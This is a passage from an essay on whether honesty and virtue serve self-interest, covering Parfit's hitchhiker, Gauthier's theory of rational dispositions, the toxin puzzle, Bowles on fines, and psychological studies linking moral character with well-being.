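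The most likely outcome may be an arms race, in which people become better at both deceiving and detecting deception. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* notes that such a race need not have a winner, but that cheats may put more effort into it because they gain so much from a successful deception. In its experiments, people who intended to defect were chosen as partners more often than expected, and people who intended to cooperate were rejected more often. If this happens widely, cheats benefit from partner choice, which is supposed to keep them in check.

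### People who help without calculating

Faces may be poor evidence of character, but people also judge it by how others make decisions. Someone who agrees to help a friend move house without first asking how many boxes there are seems more reliable than someone who asks before agreeing, even if both turn up.

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak explain this in *Cooperate without looking* (2015) with a model that takes account of motives as well as actions. *Cooperating Without Looking*, a companion paper, calls it the envelope game. In each round, an envelope contains the size of player A's temptation to defect, which is usually small but occasionally large. A can open the envelope before deciding whether to cooperate. B sees whether she opened it and what she did, then decides whether to keep dealing with her.

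Suppose cooperation earns A and B $2 each a round, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round as long as B stays. A can expect $20 in total from cooperating. Defecting usually earns her $3, but in one round in ten it earns her $50. If she looks, she will defect when she sees the $50, because it is more than the $20 she expects from cooperating. If she doesn't look, defecting earns her only $7.70 on average, so she prefers to cooperate.

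Suppose also that B loses $30 when A defects in one of those very tempting rounds. If A looks and defects only in those rounds, B averages 0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $30, a loss of $1.20 a round, so he should leave as soon as he sees her open an envelope. If she never opens one, he gains $2 a round and should stay. So A does better by not looking, even though she will sometimes pass up $50 without knowing it.

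This partly answers a problem for Gauthier and Friedman, which is that an employer cannot detect whether a bookkeeper would steal a million dollars if she ever had the chance. He may be able to detect, though, that she is the sort of person who works out what she could get away with. But the model assumes that B can see whether A looks in the envelope. Hume's knave calculates in private, and if A could look secretly, she could have both B's trust and the $50.

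"Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness" (Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand, 2016) tested whether people help without calculating the cost in order to show that they can be trusted. In one experiment, participants could find out how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. In another, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they made their decision. Observers trusted the uncalculating helpers more than those who calculated first, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

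People evidently put on some of this behaviour for an audience, as the worry about imitation predicts, but it remained informative. Perhaps it is easier for people to smile as if they were honest than to give up the chance to find out how much they would lose by being honest. Not looking also protects people from the slide Hume described, since a person who never works out her chances of getting caught cannot get used to accepting worse odds.

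### Rules made for knaves

Allan wants the law to deal with the knaves who cannot be persuaded by argument. Hume himself endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave. This is a precaution, since rules that work even when everyone is selfish should work no matter how many people actually are selfish.

In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, the economist Samuel Bowles argues that this precaution can backfire. Rules that appeal only to self-interest may weaken people's other reasons for behaving well, and so produce the knaves they were meant to control. He traces the idea behind such rules to Machiavelli, who wrote that lawmakers must assume that all men are wicked. Aristotle had thought that good laws should instead give citizens good habits.

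His best-known example is an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, published in 2000. Six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, while other centres, used for comparison, did not. Lateness at the six centres doubled, and it stayed as high when they dropped the fine after 12 weeks. Bowles thinks the fine turned lateness into something parents could buy, so they no longer felt obliged to spare the teachers the inconvenience.

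He acknowledges other possible explanations. Before the fine, for instance, parents may have feared that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often, and a small fine may have convinced them that nothing worse would happen. If so, they had been acting from self-interest all along. The experiment shows clearly that a penalty can increase the behaviour it penalises, but it is weaker evidence about why.

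Bowles also describes how the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit in December 2001. Ten times as many firemen called in sick that Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and over the next year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. There was no comparison group, and a dispute with management may explain part of the increase. But the firemen had taken fewer than half as many sick days when their paid leave was unlimited.

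In another experiment he cites, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the adult rewarded them with a toy, they helped 40 per cent less. This is harder to explain by calculation, since toddlers are unlikely to have worked out how much their help was worth.

Being taught that people are selfish might have a similar effect. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports preliminary evidence that exposure to economists' model of self-interest makes people behave more selfishly. This is hard to confirm, because selfish people may also be more likely to study economics.

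Penalties can still work. Bowles thinks a large enough fine would have made the parents punctual, and a heavier penalty would have made the firemen comply. But he doubts that any system of fines could make a fireman brave, because bravery is too hard to measure. An employer who relies on penalties may get only the conduct he can observe.

Whether a rule made for knaves does more good than harm depends partly on how many knaves there are. Suppose that 10 of a firm's 100 employees each add $100 a month to their expense claims. A new system of checks and small fines stops eight of them, which saves $800 a month. But if the system offends the honest employees, and more than eight of those 90 start padding their claims by the same amount, the firm loses money. If 50 employees had been cheating, the system would stop 40 of them at the same rate, and the firm would lose money only if more than 40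 of the 50 honest employees started cheating.

Bowles thinks that lawmakers can use penalties and still rely on good character. He suggests that penalties often do harm because of what people take them to mean, for example that their employer distrusts them or that they may be late if they pay. The day-care centres might have done better to explain that late parents kept teachers from their own families, and to fine only parents who were repeatedly late. Punctual parents would then have had no reason to think that the centres were selling extra time.

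## Is it rational to stay honest when cheating has become the better choice?

Laws and fines leave some safe opportunities to cheat. A person may get a job, a loan or a lift because she is honest, and then find that she could break her word and keep the benefit without consequences. Becoming trustworthy may have been in her interest, but keeping her word now is not, and philosophers disagree about whether it is still rational for her to keep it.

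### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward to take him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, so she leaves him there for the night.

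Deciding to pay doesn't help him, because he can't decide to do something that he knows he won't do. Suppose that a night in the desert is as bad for him as losing $5,000, and that the reward is $1,000. A trustworthy man would have lost only $1,000, while this man loses the equivalent of $5,000. But if he did somehow get home, refusing to pay would leave him $1,000 better off.

Sidgwick described an early form of this problem. He imagined an egoist who resolves to devote himself to virtue and gradually forms strong habits by acting on that resolution. Sidgwick thought such habits could never gain "irresistible control over a sane and reasonable will". When virtue demanded an extreme sacrifice, the man would inevitably notice how imprudent it was. If he still regarded his own interest as the reasonable ultimate end, he could always "deliberate afresh", whatever he had done before.

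The egoist could escape only by changing his convictions so that he preferred duty to interest. Sidgwick doubted that this would make most people happier, but he was considering only the pleasures of virtue. The stranded man would also get a lift home, which would benefit him even if virtue gave him no pleasure. His difficulty is that he can foresee in the desert that he will reconsider whether to keep his word once he gets home.

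### Rational irrationality

Parfit agrees that the man should make himself trustworthy if he can. But on the self-interest theory, Parfit's name for rational egoism, it would still be irrational for him to pay. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.

He supports this with a case based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber may still kill them all to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He says that he loves his children, and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is not.

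Parfit's other example, which is closer to ordinary life, is Kate, a writer who cares more about the quality of her books than about anything else. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would do that only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If her good consists in happiness, she acts irrationally when she overworks, but it would also be irrational for her to get rid of the desire that makes her do it. She can accept the occasional collapse as worth it to keep that desire. An honest person could think of the $1,000 in the same way.

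The stranded man may be unable to become trustworthy while he believes that paying is irrational. The self-interest theory then implies that he should lose this belief, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist, who would also have to make him forget why he wanted to lose it. If nobody could deceive anyone else, the theory might imply that everyone should stop believing it. Parfit calls a theory with this implication self-effacing. He doesn't think this shows that the theory is false. A dying man might be happier if a hypnotist convinced him that he was healthy, but his belief would still be false.

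Some philosophers have argued that if self-interest gives people a reason to believe that keeping costly promises is rational, then keeping them is rational. Parfit answers that the self-interest theory doesn't support this belief, whether the theory is true or false. If the theory is true, the belief is false, because the two contradict each other. If the theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

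### Judging acts by dispositions

Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* that if a disposition is rational to have, it is also rational to act on. Being trustworthy is in the stranded man's interest, so on this view it is rational for him to pay.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests this view with a story about a man and a woman on a desert island. The man has a bomb and keeps threatening to blow them both up unless the woman works as his slave. She turns herself into someone who ignores all threats, and makes sure that he can see this. The change will almost certainly free her, since he doesn't want to die. But he briefly forgets that she has changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. She knows that he carries out his threats. On Gauthier's view, it is still rational for her to refuse and be killed, because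 her disposition was worth acquiring.

Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit replies with a version of the story in which ignoring threats once saved her life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has still made her life go better on the whole, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that she should keep the coconut and die.

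Gauthier could say instead that a disposition makes an act rational only if the disposition is worth having at the time of the act. It would then be rational for her to hand over the coconut, but also for the stranded man to keep his money. Trustworthiness benefits him while he is negotiating in the desert, but once he is home, he would do better to lose it just long enough to refuse to pay.

Zenzinger describes a similar problem for people who can see each other's dispositions but can also change them. If one player commits herself to cooperating, the other does better by switching to exploitation. The first player foresees this and doesn't commit herself. Gauthier therefore needs dispositions that people cannot drop at will. Having such a disposition might get the man his lift, but it would not show that paying is rational. Similarly, if the woman on the island dies because she cannot bring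 herself to give up the coconut, her death still achieves nothing.

### Judging acts by ways of deliberating

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends a different version of his view, using a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he cares nothing for his neighbour, so once she has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping her. If he always does what will be best for him from that moment on, she will expect this and refuse to help, and he will harvest alone.

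He concludes that this is a bad way to deliberate. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go as well as possible, counting the effects of both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if rational deliberation supports it. So the farmer should return the help, even though he would be better off leaving for Florida at once.

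Someone might object that reasoning can be useful without being correct, just as a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier replies that beliefs must be judged by whether they are true, but that acts have no comparable standard apart from good deliberation. If the aim is to live as well as possible, he thinks it is a mistake to define rational deliberation in a way that defeats that aim.

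Parfit thinks a theory of rationality can be correct even if being rational is sometimes a disadvantage. Crazy reasoning about facts would still be crazy even if it were in someone's interest. Darwall (2022) traces the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier to how a theory of rational action should relate to a theory of the rational person. Gauthier thinks that what a rational person would do determines which acts are rational, while Parfit thinks a person can have good reason to be someone who sometimes acts irrationally.

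In Gauthier's new version, people should decide whether to keep an assurance by comparing how their lives will go if they keep it with how they would have gone if they had never given it. The stranded man should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than spending a night in the desert. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. But a buyer who offers $100 for something he could have had for $50 must pay the $100, as long as the item is worth that much to him.

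The test also gives Gauthier a reason to treat threats differently from promises. Someone who carries out a threat after it has failed usually ends up worse off than if she had never made it. He admits that his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence would then be mistaken.

But the test makes promises unreliable when luck is involved. Suppose the man gets home and learns that a free bus passed his car ten minutes after he left. He would have been better off without the promise, so the test allows him to break it. A driver who foresees this may not stop for him.

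Gauthier gives a numerical example of this problem. Mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth 5. Mutual help therefore averages 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But if he will keep the promise only when he is lucky, his neighbour, who gets 10 if he keeps it, can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping him. She can get 9 by working alone, so she refuses.

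His solution is to let people adopt policies, which they follow even when doing so turns out badly in a particular case. This makes promises more reliable, but it can also make it rational to carry out some threats. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices, and then have to retaliate at a loss.

### Resolute choice and whole policies

The American philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished two ways of dealing with a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A sophisticated chooser predicts the temptation and considers only plans that she would carry out, or she pays to bind herself. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it. In the desert, a sophisticated chooser might leave her watch with the driver as security and have to spend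 $100 to get it back. A resolute chooser would save the $100, provided that the driver could see that she was resolute.

Levy (2009) reports in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that McClennen described this kind of choice as a coordination problem within one person. The comparison is attractive because the man on the doorstep owes his comfort to the resolve he had in the desert. But when two people coordinate, both have something to gain, whereas the man on the doorstep already has everything the plan could give him.

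In some newer decision theories, people choose between whole policies, or between ways of deciding, instead of single acts. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses as if he were settling the result of his way of deciding everywhere it has an effect, including in other people's predictions of him. If the driver predicts the man's behaviour by working out how he thinks, the man should ask which way of deciding does best when she predicts him in this way.

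Suppose she predicts correctly with probability *a*. If he would pay, he loses $1,000 when she is right and $5,000 when she is wrong, an average of 5,000 − 4,000*a* dollars. If he would not pay, he loses $5,000 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, an average of 5,000*a* dollars. He does better as someone who would pay if *a* is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent, so she needs to predict only slightly better than chance.

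This calculation shows which policy is best for someone who is still in the desert. On the doorstep, the man knows that the driver has already brought him home and that refusing to pay won't send him back. Some decision theorists reply that he should choose as if he did not yet know this. That works in a puzzle, which has a definite starting point. In real life, people have to decide which facts to set aside, and what is best for them may depend on which ones they choose.

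### The toxin puzzle and the hair-puller

One reason to think the stranded man should pay is that he owes the driver money. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which nobody owes anyone anything. According to *Just Imagine* (2023), it grew out of his work on deterrence, where a person may gain by intending to retaliate but not by retaliating. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will get the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink the toxin.

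Levy sets out Kavka's argument that you cannot win. You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will then bring you nothing but pain. Nobody can intend to do something that they believe they will have no good reason to do and a strong reason not to do, so you cannot form the intention to drink it.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. He points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth ready to release the toxin, if this would convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink it would save you that unpleasant night. This shows that the intention is worth having, but not that you should drink the toxin if nobody has strapped you down.

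Levy objects that Gauthier has reversed the usual relation between acts and intentions. It normally makes sense to intend to go to the dentist because it makes sense to go, but Gauthier claims that drinking makes sense because it made sense to intend to drink. Levy also denies that the intention is a promise to yourself that you must keep, since you formed it to make money and you now have the money. His objection seems right to methodical egoists, but anyone who accepts it tonight cannot form the intention and so cannot win the million.

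In a variation, you don't even need to form an intention. Suppose someone offers you $10 million to press a button. For the next four hours, the button will dispose you to tear out a handful of your hair whenever you hear a certain word. You press it, collect the money and go home, where a friend happens to say the word. Pressing the button was obviously rational. But you have no reason to tear out your hair, because you were paid for pressing the button, whatever you did afterwards.

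| How to judge the act | Pay the driver? | Drink the toxin? | Tear out your hair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own consequences | No | No | No |
| By whether the disposition was worth acquiring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By Gauthier's later test | Yes | Yes | No |
| By resolute choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| By the best policy | Yes | Yes, if the scan tracks what you would do | No |

The hair case is a strong objection to Gauthier's earlier view, but his later test avoids it. You could not have sincerely promised to pay the driver while intending not to pay, but you could have pressed the button while intending to leave your hair alone. Resolute choosers can say they never planned to tear their hair out. On the policy view, leaving your hair alone is best because the payment did not depend on whether you tore it out.

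### Bargains that nobody made

Suppose that you foolishly turned down the $10 million. You have neither the money nor the disposition, and it would be absurd to tear out your hair just because it would have been rational to press the button. It would be equally absurd if nobody had made you the offer. The fair bargain that Gauthier tells people to honour never took place either, so he needs to explain why that bargain matters but the hair-tearing one does not.

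He also needs to explain why people should follow the terms of one imaginary bargain instead of another. Suppose an upstream farmer can take all the water from a river and make $90, leaving the downstream farmer with $10. If they share the water equally, each makes $60. If they had bargained before knowing who would get which farm, they would probably have agreed to share equally. If they had already known, the upstream farmer would have insisted on more than $90. They might have shared the water and split the extra $20 it produced equally, with the downstream farmer paying the upstream farmer $40. The upstream farmer would then have $100 and the downstream farmer $20.

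The parties would have agreed to either bargain, but the egoist upstream gets $60 from one and $100 from the other, so he has no reason to prefer the first. If no actual deal is on offer, he has no reason to follow either. A real promise is different because somebody relied on it, as the driver did when he took the man home.

### Caring, habit and calculation

A person who only calculates what will be best from now on will not pay the driver once he is home, so he will get home only if he can deceive her. Someone who accepts Gauthier's later test also calculates, but he can sincerely promise to pay, even if he does not care about her at all. However, he will stay honest only as long as he accepts a disputed theory of rationality, and once he is home, he has a $1,000 incentive to reconsider it.

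Habit may be enough to keep people honest when the temptation is small, because they often keep their word without thinking about it. Sidgwick's point applies when the stakes are higher, since a man who pays a $20 debt automatically will probably stop to think before he pays $100,000. If he still pays out of habit, Parfit would say that he acted irrationally in self-interested terms, though it may have been rational to keep the habit.

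MacIntosh (2022) considers a more thorough change, in which people come to care more about keeping promises than about their original goals. A man who has changed in this way can reconsider on his doorstep and still decide to pay, because that is now what he most wants. Paying is then rational on the instrumental theory of rationality, but on rational egoism it may still be a sacrifice, since getting what he most wants may not be best for him. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call it bad faith to change one's aims for a benefit, but he disagrees.

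People also find it hard to start caring about something just because caring would be useful. Parfit notes that people can change their motives by forming habits, changing their work, reading certain books or having children. These all take time, and the stranded man has only the few minutes before the driver leaves.

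## Do virtuous people in fact live better?

Unlike the man stranded in the desert, most people have years to form a habit, but they still need to know whether it is worth forming. Hursthouse thought virtue was the only reliable bet for a flourishing life, but part of her evidence was how happy people seem. Psychologists have compared people's character with what they say about their own lives. Most of these studies can show only that virtue and well-being go together. A few experiments can show whether virtue causes well-being, but they are about generosity, not honesty.

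### Asking people's acquaintances

In *Are moral people happier?*, Sun, Wu and Goodwin (2025) compared people's own reports of how well their lives are going with how moral they seem to those who know them. Sun, a psychologist, explains in the online magazine Psyche that they first asked Americans which traits matter most morally. The answers were compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability.

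The researchers did not ask people to rate themselves on these traits, because they doubted that everyone would be candid. *Being good to look good* argues that people who describe themselves as highly moral are partly expressing a wish to appear good, and it links such descriptions to double standards among people who care a lot about their reputation. Self-ratings can also create a false correlation between virtue and happiness, because a man who thinks well of everything about himself will say he is both honest and happy, even if he is neither.

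In the first study, friends, relatives and partners rated the character of American students in two samples, one of 221 and one of 286. Students with better ratings tended to find their lives more meaningful in both samples, but they were happier in only one. In the second study, 711 Chinese employees rated their coworkers confidentially. Coworkers with better ratings reported more meaning and more happiness.

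Few students or engineers are extremely moral or immoral, so the third study looked for people nearer the extremes. Americans each named two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two in between. Of the people they named, 281 reported their own well-being and suggested other acquaintances, who rated them again. The more moral people were happier here too. The least moral participants may not have been typical of immoral people, since they had all kept at least one acquaintance and agreed to fill in a questionnaire.

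These links generally remained when Sun and colleagues controlled for religiosity and for how much the raters liked the person. Liking matters because people may overrate the honesty of a cheerful friend. The researchers also found no significant difference in how strongly kindness and integrity correlated with well-being. Earlier research had mostly studied kindness, whereas Hume's knave raises a problem about honesty.

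None of this shows that becoming more moral would make anyone happier. Sun suggests that some people may behave worse because they are too preoccupied with their own distress to care much about others. Something else, such as a secure childhood, might also make people kinder and happier. Sun found tentative signs that moral people are happier partly because they have better relationships and others like and respect them more. If so, much of the benefit comes from how other people respond, as Hobbes and Friedman would expect.

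### What a good reputation shows

In a study like Sun's, Glaucon's unjust man with a perfect reputation would score higher for morality than his just man whom everyone thinks wicked. A bookkeeper who stole once and told nobody would score as high as an honest one. The studies therefore show that people with a good reputation tend to live better, which even Hobbes's Foole could accept.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 people have excellent reputations. Ninety of them are honest and rate their happiness at 7 out of 10 on average, while the other ten are secret cheats and average 8. Another 100 people are known cheats and average 6.5. A survey would find that people with good reputations average 7.1, well above the known cheats, even though the secret cheats are the happiest group.

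How often reputation differs this much from character depends on how well people know each other. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* reports that friends, relatives and acquaintances agreed to some extent about a person's character, both with each other and with the person. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, studied 458 people and separated what they and their acquaintances agreed on about their character from what only one side believed. People whose character was rated higher in the shared view gave away more money in a laboratory game, so the ratings are some evidence of conduct. But the researchers also found that impressions of moral character are largely idiosyncratic and depend heavily on how favourably the rater tends to judge people in general.

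Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, doubt that anyone could measure how good a person is overall. A rater would have to decide how much honesty counts against compassion. The rater would also have to know the circumstances, since giving away a $100 windfall is less admirable if the giver's children need dental work. And raters who apply their own group's standards may apply the wrong ones. The neighbours of a Georgian who hid a fugitive slave would probably have given him a terrible rating.

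If raters' mistakes about people's character are random, they hide part of any real connection between character and happiness, so the connection may be stronger than it looks. Mistakes can make virtue look more beneficial than it is only if they depend on how well a person's life is going, as when raters mistake a successful cheat for an honest man.

### Virtues that are unpleasant to exercise

Being generous is often enjoyable, but compassion requires someone to be suffering, patience requires something irritating, and self-control means giving up something one wants. *Is Virtue Good for You?* (2025), by Michael Prinzing and colleagues, tested whether these three virtues are also associated with well-being. About 240 teenagers answered questions three times a day for three weeks, and about 980 adults described the previous day episode by episode, for a total of 43,164 reported moments.

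The researchers could therefore compare each person with other people and with himself at other times. If a man always exaggerates his patience when he rates himself, his vanity cannot explain why he feels better when he is more patient than usual. A good night's sleep could still explain it, since it might make him both more patient and more cheerful.

Among the teenagers, all three virtues were associated with greater well-being. Prinzing (2026), in *Aristotle was right*, reports that the adults felt worse in situations calling for these virtues than in others, but that those who responded more virtuously seemed to cope better. Weekly SA Mirror's *Does Being Moral Make You Happier?* reports that only patience consistently improved people's mood. Compassion was associated with both more positive feelings and more negative ones. People with more self-control were happier in general, but they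 felt worse than usual when they exercised it. All three virtues were associated with a stronger sense that what the person was doing was meaningful.

On a hedonistic theory, an hour of self-control that is meaningful but unpleasant is a loss unless it brings more pleasure later. Someone who thinks worthwhile activity is itself part of a good life could count the same hour as a gain.

The study also compares people who respond well to a difficult situation with people who respond badly to it, not with people who avoid such situations. Sidgwick's sympathetic nurse may feel better on days when she is compassionate, but she might still be happier working in an office. If the situations that call for compassion are unpleasant, an egoist has a reason to avoid them.

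Patience and self-control also help people who treat others badly. Sidgwick's imagined egoist, who steals modest sums at long intervals, would need both. Of the three virtues in the study, only compassion is mainly about concern for other people, and it had a mixed effect on mood.

### Caring about being good and noticing moral problems

In *The (Un)Happy Moralist?*, Taher, Goutallier and colleagues (2025) distinguished two ways of taking morality seriously. People with a strong moral identity say that having virtues such as kindness and honesty is an important part of who they are. People high in moral attentiveness often notice moral questions in everyday life and agree with statements such as "In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas."

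The researchers gave 149 psychology students in Australia questionnaires on both. The table shows how strongly each correlated with measures of well-being, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no connection. With a sample this size, correlations between about −0.16 and 0.16 could easily be due to chance.

| | Moral identity | Moral attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | 0.40 | −0.03 |
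| Meaning in life | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Happiness | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Feeling connected to others | 0.35 | −0.08 |
| Depression | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Rumination (dwelling on distressing thoughts) | 0.14 | 0.21 |

A correlation of 0.21 is modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half for moral identity would also be in the top half for happiness, compared with 50 if the two were unconnected. Moral identity was associated with students judging their lives to be good, but had no clear connection with how often they felt good or bad.

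There was no statistically significant difference in happiness between attentive students and others. But some of the attentive students also had a strong moral identity, which may have hidden a difference. Among students with the same level of moral identity, the more attentive ones were somewhat less happy and felt less connected to other people. Two further samples gave broadly similar results.

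In a second study, 118 students answered questions every day for two weeks. On days when being a good person mattered more to them than usual, they were more satisfied and found life more meaningful. They had more negative feelings and ruminated more on days when they noticed more moral questions. But neither attitude predicted their well-being the next day, except that they ruminated slightly more after days when they scored high on noticing moral questions or on one of the two measures of how much being a good person mattered to them. This makes it less likely that caring about morality makes people happier the next day, though the study had too few students to rule out a small effect.

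Both studies asked people what they thought and felt, not what they did. A person may consider honesty central to who she is and still inflate her expense claims. *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* suggests that moral identity may be associated with self-esteem mainly because it leads people to judge themselves favourably. If that is right, people could get part of the benefit by overestimating their own virtue. Anxiety may also make people notice more dilemmas.

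The results count against the idea that the best life is one of constant moral vigilance. An honest person who never considers pocketing the $500 may be better off than one who considers it every day but never takes it. The first person is also easier to trust, as the envelope game showed.

### Experiments on giving

To find out whether kindness makes people happier, researchers have to assign people at random to act kindly or not. In 2008, the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people $5 or $20 to spend that day, and told some to spend it on themselves and others to spend it on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier that evening, and the amount made no difference.

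Forty-six people is a very small sample, so Aknin and colleagues ran three much larger experiments, published in 2020. They registered their predictions in advance, which stops researchers from searching the data afterwards for any favourable result. In the first experiment, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger felt happier. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and the two groups were equally happy. The researchers thought that many of these adults had not taken the task seriously, so they changed it slightly and tried again with 5,199 people. This time, those who recalled spending on others were slightly happier.

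Other acts of kindness have similar effects. A 2018 review by the anthropologist Oliver Curry and colleagues combined 27 experiments with about 4,000 participants and found that performing acts of kindness raised happiness by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from those who had performed acts of kindness and one from those who had not, the first would be happier about 58 times in 100.

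These experiments are good evidence that giving a small gift can please people more than buying themselves a small treat. That is enough to refute the claim that people always gain by keeping what they have. But researchers usually measured happiness soon after the gift. The givers also gave up little, and someone who enjoys spending $5 on a friend may not enjoy giving up $50,000.

In a 2020 experiment with higher stakes, by the economists Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber, each participant either triggered a €350 donation, enough to save one human life on average, or received €100. Participants chose between two lotteries, one with a better chance of saving a life. Because luck then decided the result, the researchers could compare people who had made the same choice but got different results.

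Shortly afterwards, the people who had saved a life were slightly happier than those who had received €100. A month later, they were less happy. This was true even of those who had chosen the lottery that was more likely to save a life, so even people who had wanted to help would have been happier at that point with the money.

The donors may still have chosen well. If a person's good consists in getting what she wants, and she most wanted to save the stranger, the donation may have been better for her even though the money would have left her happier. If her good consists only in happiness, saving the life was a small sacrifice. The result comes from a single experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that the pleasure of giving lasts as long as the loss of the money.

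### Money, power and respect

Timothy Judge, Beth Livingston and Charlice Hurst found some support in 2012 for the common belief that ruthless people get further at work. In one of the American surveys they used, men who scored low on agreeableness earned about 18 per cent more than men who scored high, and the difference among women was about 5 per cent. But agreeableness is not the same as virtue. Agreeable people tend to be warm and trusting, and they dislike conflict. A man can argue hard for a higher salary without deceiving anyone.

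In a 2020 article, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues used surveys from the United States and Europe to study selfishness. People who helped others, or who said that helping others was important, tended to earn more and have more children than selfish people. Moderately unselfish people earned the most. This fits the view that treating others fairly benefits people because others reward it, and also Sidgwick's view that it does so only up to a point. Some of the surveys followed the same people over time, which makes it less likely that unselfish people were generous only because they were already rich. But other differences between selfish and unselfish people could explain part of the result.

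A study of power, also from 2020, helps to explain why selfish people do not do better than others. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured the personalities of students before they started their careers, and about 14 years later asked how much power they had at work. Those who had been selfish, combative and manipulative had no more power than the others. They were more aggressive, which helped them, but less generous, which held them back, and the two effects cancelled out. So a young person who expects to rise by being ruthless is probably mistaken, but the study gives no reason to expect a pleasant person to rise faster.

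Moral people seem to earn respect. In the study by Pringle and colleagues, people who saw themselves as moral, and whose acquaintances agreed, were more respected. But respect does not always go to those who do the most good. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (2025) reports seven studies of how people choose charities. Participants thought worse of donors who worked out which charity would do the most good than of donors who followed their feelings. They also expected others to judge them this way, and were more likely to give to moving but less effective causes when their reputation was at stake. These findings support Sidgwick's complaint that reputation rewards the appearance of usefulness.

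None of these studies identifies people who are generally honest but cheat once when it is safe. The selfish people in Eriksson's surveys were those who said they cared little about helping others or seldom did it, and a careful knave may often help others visibly. So these results are much stronger evidence against open selfishness than against the conduct of Hume's knave.

### What people expect

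Most people do not work hard at becoming more virtuous, though one might expect them to if virtue benefited them as much as eudaimonists say. *What's in It for Me?* (2025), by Sun and Jonathan Berman of London Business School, reports four studies on why people who want to improve themselves are less interested in improving morally. The studies were run in Britain with a total of 966 participants.

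One reason was that participants thought they had fewer moral faults than other faults. The other was that they expected to gain more from other changes. *What's In It for Me?* found that they believed becoming more moral would improve their lives, but that becoming more intelligent or efficient would do more for their goals, and becoming less anxious or more sociable would do more for their happiness. It found no support for the idea that people think moral traits are harder to change.

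London Business School's *What's in it for me?* defined morality partly in terms of self-sacrifice in its first study. The researchers worried that this made being moral sound disadvantageous, so they removed self-sacrifice from the definition in the next study. Participants still did not think that being more moral would leave them worse off overall, but they expected other improvements to help them more.

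This is a sensible way for an egoist to reason, because time is limited. Suppose a woman's happiness would rise by 0.1 points out of 10 if she spent a year working on her honesty, and by 0.5 if she spent it working on her anxiety. Both would benefit her, but she would do better to work on her anxiety. So virtue can benefit people without self-interest giving them a reason to pursue it before other things. When people do want to improve morally, they mostly seem to have their own benefit in mind, according to an earlier study by Sun and colleagues reported in *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023).

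Zhou (2026), in *Is It Good to be Good?*, asked 111 Americans aged 11 to 67 whether acting morally is good for the person who does it. 86 per cent said that it generally is, most often because it feels good or because other people respond well. But 87 per cent said that it sometimes is not. These answers are consistent, since they amount roughly to the character claim without the coincidence thesis.

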